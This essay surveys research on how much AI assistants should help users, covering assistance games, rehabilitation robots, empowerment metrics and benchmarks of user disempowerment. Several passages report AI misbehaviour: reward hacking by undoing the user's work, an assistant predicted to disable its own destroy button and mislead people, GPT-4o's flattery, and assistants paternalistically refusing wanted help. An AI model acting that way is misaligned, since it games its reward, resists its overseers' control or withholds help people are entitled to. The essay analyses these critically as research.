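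The program could also ask her first. If she answers truthfully, there is a 0.77 probability that it will make suggestions, with a value of 10.8, and a 0.23 probability that it will write everything, with a value of 9. The expected value is about 10.4, which is 0.7 more than suggesting without asking. The program should therefore ask if the interruption lowers the value to her by less than 0.7.

A question is worth the most, about 1.1, when p is at the threshold, and nothing when p is 0 or 1. If an interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, the program should ask when p is between about 0.28 and 0.83, and otherwise act without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that decides when to ask in much the same way.

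However, people don't always answer accurately. The woman may say she wants to write the toast only because that answer sounds more loving. Asking is worth 0.48 if her answer has a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.07 if the chance is 70%. An assistant that treats every answer as true will ask too often and rely too much on the answers.

It could instead offer suggestions for the first paragraph and see what she does with them. A machine that plans ahead can count what it would learn from this as part of the value of acting. But it then has to consider how she might respond to each thing it does, how it would respond to that, and so on. This is easy with two hypotheses and a short toast, but the number of possibilities soon becomes too large to work through.

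### An assistance game in Minecraft

Earlier work on assistance games mostly dealt with tiny worlds and a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and the assistant build a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid by placing and breaking blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint.

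A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their neural network predicts which kind of block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to play out possible sequences of moves, then favours moves that lead to the highest expected reward. They adapted the search procedure from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself.

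Each correct move earns 1 point and each incorrect move loses 1. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability q, placing it earns q − (1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q is above one half. The assistant can be this confident about some tasks early on. Once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing much else about the house, but it can't guess the final decorations. The assistant also learns from the person's corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

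To create simulated people for the assistant to practise with, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several ways of imitating them. Models based on the assumption that people pursue the reward almost optimally, including one close to the Boltzmann model, built much faster than real people and led to the worst assistants. The best models combined imitation of the recorded moves with some planning. An assistant trained with one of these built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's moves from 245 to 179. An assistant modelled on code autocomplete reduced them by only about five.

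Sixteen real people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer moves with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They were particularly impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections.

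The reward for a correct block is the same whoever places it, and none of the 10^400 possible goals includes the person wanting to build the roof herself. This hardly matters for participants copying a house that the researchers picked for them. But many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building, and an assistant that places blocks for them may take away some of that enjoyment.

Adding a bonus for each correct block the person places could reward the assistant for undoing her work. Suppose each of these blocks earns 1.5 points instead of 1. The assistant could break one, losing 1 point, and gain 1.5 when she replaces it, for a net gain of 0.5 each time. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner exploits its reward in the same way, except that here the person redoes the work. A single bonus for her share of the finished house would give the assistant no reason to do this repeatedly.

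Laidlaw and colleagues point out a similar danger in the opposite arrangement, where the assistant gets points only for its own moves. They tried this to make the reward less noisy, and the assistant became slightly more helpful. But they warn that an assistant trained this way may have a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can make the moves itself.

### Robots that reduce their help

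In stroke rehabilitation, the purpose of an exercise is for patients to do the work themselves, so therapists try to give only as much help as a patient needs to complete a movement. Engineers have spent about two decades building this principle, called assist-as-needed, into robots that support a patient's arm or leg.

The main difficulty is slacking, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) describes as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when a person's errors are small. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes patients with spinal cord injuries who used 60% less energy when walking in a stiff robot than when therapists helped them by hand.

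Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, measured slacking in 11 people with arms weakened by a stroke. The patients wore a robotic support and moved a hand from side to side to follow a target on a screen. The robot learned from their errors how much force to apply. Although the patients were told to follow the target actively, the robot ended up carrying nearly the whole weight of the arm, even for those who could lift much of it themselves.

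The researchers then added a term that steadily lowers the robot's force while errors are small. The less impaired patients did more of the lifting, and tracking errors grew but stayed under 2 cm. To choose how fast the force should fade, Wolbrecht and colleagues had run pilot tests in which a few people stayed completely passive. They picked the fastest rate at which the robot could still bring a passive arm to the target, so someone who could not help at all would still complete the movement.

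Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind for walking. Apart from a term for the impairment itself, it amounts to

next force = f × last force + g × error

where the error is how far the movement fell short and g sets how strongly the robot reacts to it. The forgetting factor f is a number between 0 and 1. If f is 0.9 and the patient makes no errors, a force of 20 newtons drops to 18 on the next movement and to less than 10 after seven. With f equal to 1, it would stay at 20 for as long as she made no errors, and she would have no need to try harder.

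A patient who needs support keeps it, because her errors restore the force. With f at 0.9 and g at 1 newton per centimetre, someone who needs 10 newtons settles 1 cm short of the target, where her error adds as much force as fades between movements. Her movements are slightly worse as a result, but this in effect lets the robot keep testing whether she can do more.

The rule comes from minimising

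error² + λ × force²

on the next step, where λ (lambda) sets how much the designer wants to avoid helping. Models of assistance usually penalise the person's effort, but this one penalises the robot's. Emken and colleagues also show that the robot must relax faster than the person does. People have a forgetting factor of their own and gradually reduce their effort when things go well. If the robot were slower to let go, the person would come to rely on it. In the derivation, any λ above zero makes the robot's factor smaller than the person's. Tests on ten healthy people, with a robot disturbing their steps to imitate an impairment, supported the prediction.

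### Whether holding back helps patients recover

More effort in a session doesn't guarantee a better recovery, and Wolbrecht and colleagues didn't test whether it led to one. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 randomised trials in which the groups did similar exercises and differed mainly in how the robot assisted them. One trial compared assist-as-needed with constant guidance in 38 people who had a stroke at least six months earlier. The assist-as-needed group improved by 4 points on a 66-point scale of arm impairment, and the constant-guidance group improved by 2. A trial with 14 people with spinal cord injuries found no significant difference between assist-as-needed and fixed help that patients triggered themselves.

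Less help isn't always better, because repeated failure can discourage people. One patient told Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer's group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" In one trial, 15 stroke patients got enough help to succeed at about 82% of their finger movements, and another 15 got only enough for 55%. Recovery didn't differ significantly, but the group with more help tended to be more motivated, and the most impaired patients seemed to benefit most from the extra help.

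Across nine trials with 272 stroke survivors, Choudhuri and colleagues found an average advantage for robotic assistance of 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.86. They rate this evidence as low certainty. The average also combines very different comparisons, such as some help against none, so it can't show how quickly help should fade. The case for fading still depends mostly on evidence that patients slack, and on one favourable trial of modest size. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot with nothing to counter slacking, and the other used a robot that moved people's wrists while they stayed passive.

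Slacking can also mislead value learning. Wolbrecht's patients had come to practise, and slacking is automatic, so most of them probably never decided to stop trying. But a system that inferred what they wanted from how hard they pushed would have concluded that they wanted the robot to lift their arms. Someone who accepts more and more of a program's sentences over a long evening may also have started slacking without deciding to.

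Still, a writing assistant can't just copy the robot's rule. The patient and her therapist have agreed that she should regain the use of her arm, and the robot can measure how far she is from the target. A woman writing a toast hasn't agreed to become a better writer, and may be happy never to improve. If the program gradually reduced its help anyway, it would be using λ, a number the designer chose for patients, as if it described her.

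### Shoelaces and enfeeblement

Russell thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes withhold help without any such agreement. When asked whether his approach would end human autonomy, he replies that in the long run people don't want to depend on machines so much that they lose their abilities and autonomy, a loss he calls enfeeblement. Machines serving human preferences would have to respect that. A good machine would therefore refuse at some point to tie your shoelaces, as parents do when it is time for a child to learn.

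Russell worries about whole societies as well as individuals. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", a machine looks after everyone, and people do little except listen to one another's lectures. Russell considers such a future a disaster and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. In his view, they did so mostly because society would have collapsed otherwise, so the habit could fade quickly once machines remove the need.

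The argument is valid but limited. If someone's preferences cover her whole future and she cares enough about staying capable, refusing to help may serve her best, which a system that considered only tonight's homework would miss.

But the argument depends on which skills each person wants to keep, and hardly anyone wants to keep them all. Most people who can't shoe a horse, for example, don't feel enfeebled. If someone doesn't value a skill for its own sake and won't need it when the machine isn't there, refusing to help her wastes her time and protects nothing she cares about.

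Assistants also differ from parents in ways that weaken the comparison. Parents know that nearly every child will need to tie shoelaces, but an assistant may not know that the man asking for help with his shoelaces has arthritis. An assistant also has no authority over an adult like the authority parents have until a child grows up. A small child depends on his parents, whereas an adult can switch to a more obliging assistant.

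The worry about society is harder to address one user at a time. The woman may want to live among people who can write their own speeches and still want a program to write hers, because one more delegated speech won't change the culture. Millions of others could reason the same way. An assistant that refused her for this reason would be protecting other people's preferences by overriding hers. That might be justified, but not simply as giving her what she really wants.

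### Who decides that she should do it herself

Refusing people help they want, for their own good, is paternalism, and some Claude users already complain about it. Russell's principles offer some protection. He argues that uncertainty about the objective should make machines more deferential, because a machine that isn't sure what people want has a reason to listen to them. A machine that refuses to tie your shoelaces, for example, must be fairly sure that it knows better than you do.

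The speech example shows how sure the program must be that the woman values contributing before it has a reason to refuse her request. Suppose she asks it to write the whole toast. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, there is a 95% chance she would ask this if she only wanted a good text for little effort, but a 10% chance if she valued contributing. Her request therefore lowers the program's belief that she values contributing from 0.77 to 0.26. This is far below the threshold of 0.625, so the program should write the toast. It would have a reason to refuse only if its belief had been above about 0.94 before she asked.

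A system that had observed her for years could become that confident, and would then treat a plain request as a slip. It could also become that confident by mistake, if its designer had left out the possibility that she is exhausted this week. So the model protects her when the machine is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong. Designers who don't want to rely on this protection can leave more of the decision to her.

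A program can start with less help and make it easy to get more. For example, it could begin with suggestions and give the woman a button that has it write the rest. If she only wanted a finished toast and presses the button after a tenth of the work, she loses about 0.3 instead of 3. A full draft is harder to undo, because she can't unread it. If she still loses 1.8 when she gets a full draft but wanted to write the toast herself, the value of p above which suggestions are the better default falls from 0.625 to about 0.14.

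This calculation assumes that she uses the button, but people often leave such controls alone, as they did with the dial on Collier and colleagues' robot arm. When people rarely change a default, the designer in practice makes the choice for them. The company behind the assistant may prefer a default that keeps people using its product.

Designers could instead ask people to set the level of help themselves, perhaps choosing hints for algebra but having the assistant fill in their tax forms. Designers then don't have to guess what people want, but people need to know how each level affects them. Like the Turkish students, they may overestimate how much they are learning and set the level too high. Slacking could also develop gradually, since a patient who can adjust the robot's force after each movement might turn it up a little at a time without ever deciding to stop exercising. If the assistant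 needs a setting for every kind of task, choosing them becomes a chore that people will want to delegate.

The case for holding back is strongest when someone has stated a goal of her own. If the student has said that she wants to learn algebra, an assistant that offers a hint first is carrying out her plan, much as the robot does for a patient who came for therapy. The assistant can remind her of the goal and let her cancel it, but it matters when the cancellation takes effect. In October, the student asked for the solution because she counted its benefit in full and its later drawbacks at only half their value. If cancelling the goal took effect only the next day, she would halve the benefit too, so the drawbacks would outweigh it and she would keep the goal.

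The same delay would make her wait on an evening when she had a good reason to want the solution. A designer could allow exceptions, but a tired student could use them too. Goals also go out of date, so an end date would help. After the day of the exam, for example, the assistant would ask about her goal again.

Stated goals don't help an assistant preserve abilities that people never thought to protect. An adult who has written letters all her life can notice that she is writing fewer of them, but a child who grows up with an assistant may never find out that she would have enjoyed writing them. Parents and schools therefore have to decide what she should practise. Russell's worry about culture is largely that they may stop thinking these abilities worth teaching when nobody needs them to earn a living.

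## Helping people without inferring their goal

Hints, defaults and stated goals all depend on some idea of what a person is trying to do, and an assistant can get that wrong. Some researchers therefore build assistants that don't infer a person's goal and instead try to increase how much she can influence what happens next. For example, if a robot controls the doors in a building and can't tell where a woman is heading, it can unlock several and let her choose.

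### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this influence in 2005 and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the greatest possible mutual information between someone's actions and what her senses pick up later. Research on assistants usually replaces her senses with the later state of the world:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

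Here s is the current state, A is her action and S′ is the next state. The mutual information I is how much learning her action reduces an observer's uncertainty about S′. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing actions, including ways she would never use.

Suppose a person has to leave a room that has only one exit. She ends up in the same corridor whatever she does, so knowing her action doesn't help an observer predict where she will go, and her empowerment is 0 bits. If the room has four exits to four different places, an observer has four equally likely outcomes to consider until learning her choice, which removes all the uncertainty. Her empowerment is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. But if a faulty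 lock opened one of the four exits at random whichever one she tried, her empowerment would be 0 again.

The maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example that amounts to a panel where 99 buttons open one door and the hundredth opens another. Someone who presses buttons at random nearly always gets the first door, so the mutual information between button and door is only about 0.08 bits. Pressing the hundredth button half the time raises it to 1 bit, the most that two doors allow.

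### Opening doors and landing spacecraft

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In its example, a robot controls four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer this might open B by mistake. A robot that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

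They then simulated a person on a grid with a heavy block on each side of her. An assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates always freed her to reach it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't one of the two, she reached it only 55% of the time. The assistant sometimes pushed a block onto her goal, and she then stood next to it and did nothing that could correct the mistake. An assistant that maximised her empowerment always succeeded, though she needed 4.8 steps.

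Twenty people also tried the method in Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, which could override the player's controls. Training rewarded both copilots for landing in the right place, although neither could see where that was. It also rewarded one of them for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot rewarded for empowerment and 17% with the other.

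Computing real empowerment takes too long for a live game, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the lander reached in ten random simulated flights. A steady lander can reach more positions than one that is already tumbling, so the copilot learned to steady it. Players rated their control higher with this copilot (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but after correcting for the number of questions, the difference could be due to chance. Their comments suggest they gave up some sideways control for stability.

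### Learning the measure from behaviour

Simulating random futures doesn't work well in complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to recognise which later states actually followed from a given moment. One network is given the person's latest action and another isn't. If the first is much better at recognising those states, the action made a difference, and the assistant earns a reward.

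This method measures a quantity called effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. Someone in the room with four exits who always uses the same one has an empowerment of 2 bits but an effective empowerment of 0. The measure therefore doesn't count options that people never use, or a veto that someone wants to keep but doesn't expect to need.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the assistant passed ingredients and dishes to a program trained to imitate human players. The average scores were:

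| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the new assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the player's lead without a model of what the player wanted. But no real people took part, and inferring the reward was a weak comparison because in two of the kitchens it did no better than acting at random.

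### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a method called Empower. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to fix the part that the assistant guessed wrong. Empower trains an assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

The training needs only a collection of finished programs. The method cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to measure how surprising each of the following tokens (short pieces of text) is. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of its probability, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit. The method adds up the surprise from the cut onward and keeps the longest stretch whose total stays below a threshold. The assistant then learns to write exactly that stretch and stop.

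Suppose a program for wedding invitations breaks off after "for guest in", and the threshold is 1:

| Next token | Surprise | Running total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| guests | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| : | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| (new line) | 0.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| invite | 2.5 | 2.9 | No |

The assistant learns to finish the line and let the programmer write what should happen to each guest. The model gives the three kept tokens a combined probability of 76%, but all four only 13%.

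Predictability is linked to empowerment because a choice everyone could have predicted carries little information about the future, so a predictable token can't have much influence in this sense. Unpredictable tokens may also have little influence. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

Eighteen people compared the Empower assistant with the same model without the training, cut off after 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researcher knew which version was running. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Most (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower version more. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, against 333), and participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other version's. By my arithmetic from these averages, a typical participant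 accepted fewer suggestions from the Empower version (about 17) than from the other (about 21), even though most preferred the Empower version.

They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 versus 12.9), but the suggestions were about half as long, so this doesn't show that people kept a larger share of the text.

We can't tell from the study whether people liked where the assistant stopped or just liked shorter and rarer interruptions. Simulations suggest that where it stops matters. With a language model standing in for the programmer, one assistant trained with Empower led to more than twice as many solved problems as the best alternative, and the alternatives included assistants that stopped after 10 tokens. All of these tests used competition problems, which differ a good deal from everyday programming.

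### Counting the goals within reach

Bits of influence don't show whether someone can get what she wants. In August 2025, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed scoring a person's power by the goals she could reach. The assistant goes through a wide range of possible goals without guessing which one she has. For each goal it estimates V, the probability that she would reach it if she tried, and then calculates

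power = log₂ (sum of V² over all the goals)

If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0. Squaring V makes the measure give more weight to having reliable options than to having many.

The estimate of V allows for human error, which should stop an assistant from overwhelming people with choices. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best menu for someone who fits the Boltzmann model has about e^β − 1 options, or 19 when β = 3. Someone with this β would pick what she wanted from 19 options only 53% of the time, compared with 83% from five. The longer menu still scores higher, at 2.4 bits against 1.8, so the formula limits choice less than it may appear to.

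They also expect an assistant that maximises this power to commit itself to responding to commands in fixed ways, because people can reach more goals when they know what each command does, and to ask for confirmation sometimes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the best policy is to ask her to confirm once. In a small simulated world, a robot trained on the 2025 version fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go.

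Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The assistant might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power its help gives them. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is undesirable, since the assistant would do it only when doing so increased human power by their measure. But if a woman wanted to get rid of her assistant and manage on her own, it would disable the button to preserve her power.

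### Options that nobody wants to use

Having options is different from wanting to use them, and using one often closes others. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the Lunar Lander copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can go almost anywhere until it touches down. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options might get in the way of that decision, and the researchers say it shouldn't.

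Many options are also worthless. Suppose one program lets the woman set her toast in any of 1,024 fonts but fixes the words, and another lets her choose among four stories but fixes the font. The first gives her 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 2. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this can happen on any scale. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose to give a person endless control over things that matter to no goal, rather than let her reach every goal she might have. In their random simulated worlds, empowerment and goal-based measures agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

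Myers and colleagues prove that more effective empowerment raises the minimum average reward that people are guaranteed over a long enough period. Their proof assumes that people's wishes are spread evenly over everything that could happen. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that without such an assumption, a highly empowered position may not help a person get what they want.

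A designer can avoid the problem with the fonts by deciding which things count. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for game characters that maximise their own empowerment. It counts only what a character is carrying and leaves out the character's health, because full control over health includes the ability to make it worse. Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a similar decision about which goals to include. For an assistant, either decision requires some knowledge of what people care about, though less than goal inference does.

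### Who does the work

Du and colleagues contrast a robot that clears heavy objects from a hallway with one that carries a person down it. They want the person to remain the main actor, but empowerment alone doesn't guarantee this. A robot that carries her wherever she asks lets her reach as many places as she could on foot. Similarly, a program that writes any toast she asks for gives her a lot of influence over the text even if she never writes a sentence. Empowerment is therefore closer to an autonomy preference than to an achievement preference. It penalizes an assistant that makes her choices for her, but not one that does all her work on command.

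Empower is more likely to take over work that someone values, because it treats predictable text as text the person would be glad to skip. That is probably true of most boilerplate code. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to be useful for writing assistance too, but a letter to one's mother can be full of predictable sentences that the writer may still want to write herself. With the same threshold, a program given all her old letters could predict more of the next one and would leave her less of it to write. A better language model would have the same effect, even if her wishes stayed the same. None of these studies tested whether people wanted to do the predictable part themselves.

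An assistant that always leaves decisions to the user can also disappoint people who would rather delegate them, including those who pay to avoid choosing. The Empower study didn't offer anyone an assistant that would finish the whole program. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for delegation better, because a button that hands over the whole task adds to the goals a person can reach. But it penalizes a long menu only for the mistakes it causes, not for being unpleasant to someone who dislikes choosing.

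Du et al. and Heitzig and Potham both suggest combining this approach with goal inference. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the assistant starts by weighting every possible goal equally, then gives more weight to the goals that the person's behaviour suggests. How fast it learns determines how far it moves from keeping the person's options open towards an assistance game. A designer could add goals such as "I wrote this myself" to the list, but inferring them would raise the same difficulties as before.

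### Other people in the room

Most of these methods consider one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant wasn't trying to help. On small grids with movable boxes, they measured how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
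|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out didn't help the user. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other assistant had allowed for them in advance. So empowerment isn't the only method that harms bystanders, and when the assistant was powerful, inferring a goal harmed them much more than empowerment did.

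Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this assistant increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the researchers point out that the method doesn't specify how much weight each person should get.

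Heitzig and Potham choose weights that protect whoever has the least power. In the simplest version, a person with w bits of power contributes −2^(−w) to the total. Two people with 1 bit each contribute −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the assistant takes away one person's last bit, that person contributes −1, and the total stays below −1 however powerful the other becomes. This rule would stop a robot from shutting a bystander in a corner to save its user a few steps. It could also require the robot to help a stranger before its owner, and people may not want to buy such a robot.

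## Testing whether an assistant respects these preferences

Designers have to find out whether an assistant leaves people the decisions and work they wanted to keep, whether it infers their goals or tries to keep their options open. The usual measures are how well it completes tasks, how much time it saves, how often people accept what it offers, and how they rate it. All four can improve while the assistant takes over work that people wanted to do themselves.

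The woman with the wedding speech values doing a good part of the writing. Suppose an update makes the program write the whole speech instead of suggesting sentences. The quality rises from 8 to 9 and her effort falls from 2 to 0. She used to accept perhaps 12 suggestions out of 30, and now she accepts one draft out of one. If the program asks her to rate the speech, she rates it higher because it is better. But by the earlier figures, the whole arrangement is now worth 9 to her instead of 10.8.

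Ratings have already misled a developer about something simpler. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too much, even though OpenAI's written rules discouraged this. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### High ratings and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar problem in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. Actions have this potential when the person lets Claude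 make choices or write messages in which her values matter, such as what to say to a partner.

One AI model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Another then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, gives these approximate frequencies:

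| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, and distorted beliefs are the most common kind. At the moderate level, handing over actions is about twice as common as either of the other two kinds. The most frequent pattern there was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message to a partner or relative and the user apparently sent it unchanged. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for software development.

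Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. For actions and value judgements, conversations with signs that the harm had happened got a thumbs-up less often than average. Some people who had sent messages Claude had written wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

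The low ratings come from different conversations than the high ones, and nobody asked the satisfied users again weeks later, so the ratings don't show that people liked the help at first and regretted it later. Regret was also one of the signs the researchers used to identify harm, so low ratings in those conversations are partly expected. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, so asking people later would also miss some harm.

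The study also covers only some of what an assistant can take away from a person. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS doesn't count. That definition is sensible for their purpose, but the figures probably leave out a programmer who would have loved to solve a problem herself and got the answer from Claude, while they might include someone who was delighted to have Claude write an awkward message to her landlord.

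Training on predicted ratings doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that disempower the user, and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. They picked the answers that scored best with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people would prefer. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

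### Testing a model before people use it

Developers can also test an assistant on simulated users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willingly by taking action. They test six behaviours that they think support it, and average the scores of 25 models:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
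|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
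| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the model needs | 24.2% |

For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible tests from a few handwritten examples and then scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 groups of similar tests and used one from each group. Another model, o3, graded the assistants' answers. Every answer starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one test of whether assistants encourage learning, a student wants help seeing why a statistic falls as she adds variables, but doesn't want the explanation itself. Giving the full answer loses 7 points, and asking no guiding questions loses 4. One model explained everything and scored 0, while another suggested a small experiment and scored 10.

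Sturgeon and colleagues checked o3's grades by having 468 people assess 900 of the answers. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. o3 scored 0.58 against the average human judgement, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. So o3 was a better guide to the general opinion than one person would be, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

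Anthropic's models did best overall, but no developer did well at everything. On leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic averaged 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1% and xAI 17.8%. On avoiding value manipulation, Meta scored 56.2% and xAI 52.0%, while Anthropic came last with 25.1%. The value manipulation test is the most relevant to people who want to do something the hard way for no practical gain, because a model that talks people out of an odd preference that loses them money might also talk someone out of writing her own speech.

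Newer models weren't reliably better. The latest ones tested, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, asked clarifying questions much more often than most earlier models, scoring between 62% and 81%. But on social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose around the time the Claude 4 models came out. But the rise was gradual, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

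An assistant could get a perfect score without respecting people's preferences. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the model to decide, gives reasons, such as stress, and says she will act on the answer. The model earns points by declining. But in the lottery experiments, about a quarter of people would pay to have someone else choose, and a model earns no points on any of the six behaviours for recognising them. In the learning tests, the student states outright that she doesn't want the answer, so the tests measure whether a model respects a stated wish but not whether it can detect an unstated one. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximise the scores.

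### Guessing the reason behind a choice

An assistant that remembers someone's earlier choices has to infer why they made them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, all of whom happen to have been family doctors. An assistant that has inferred that she wants a say in her treatment will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has picked up only on the specialty will keep recommending family doctors.

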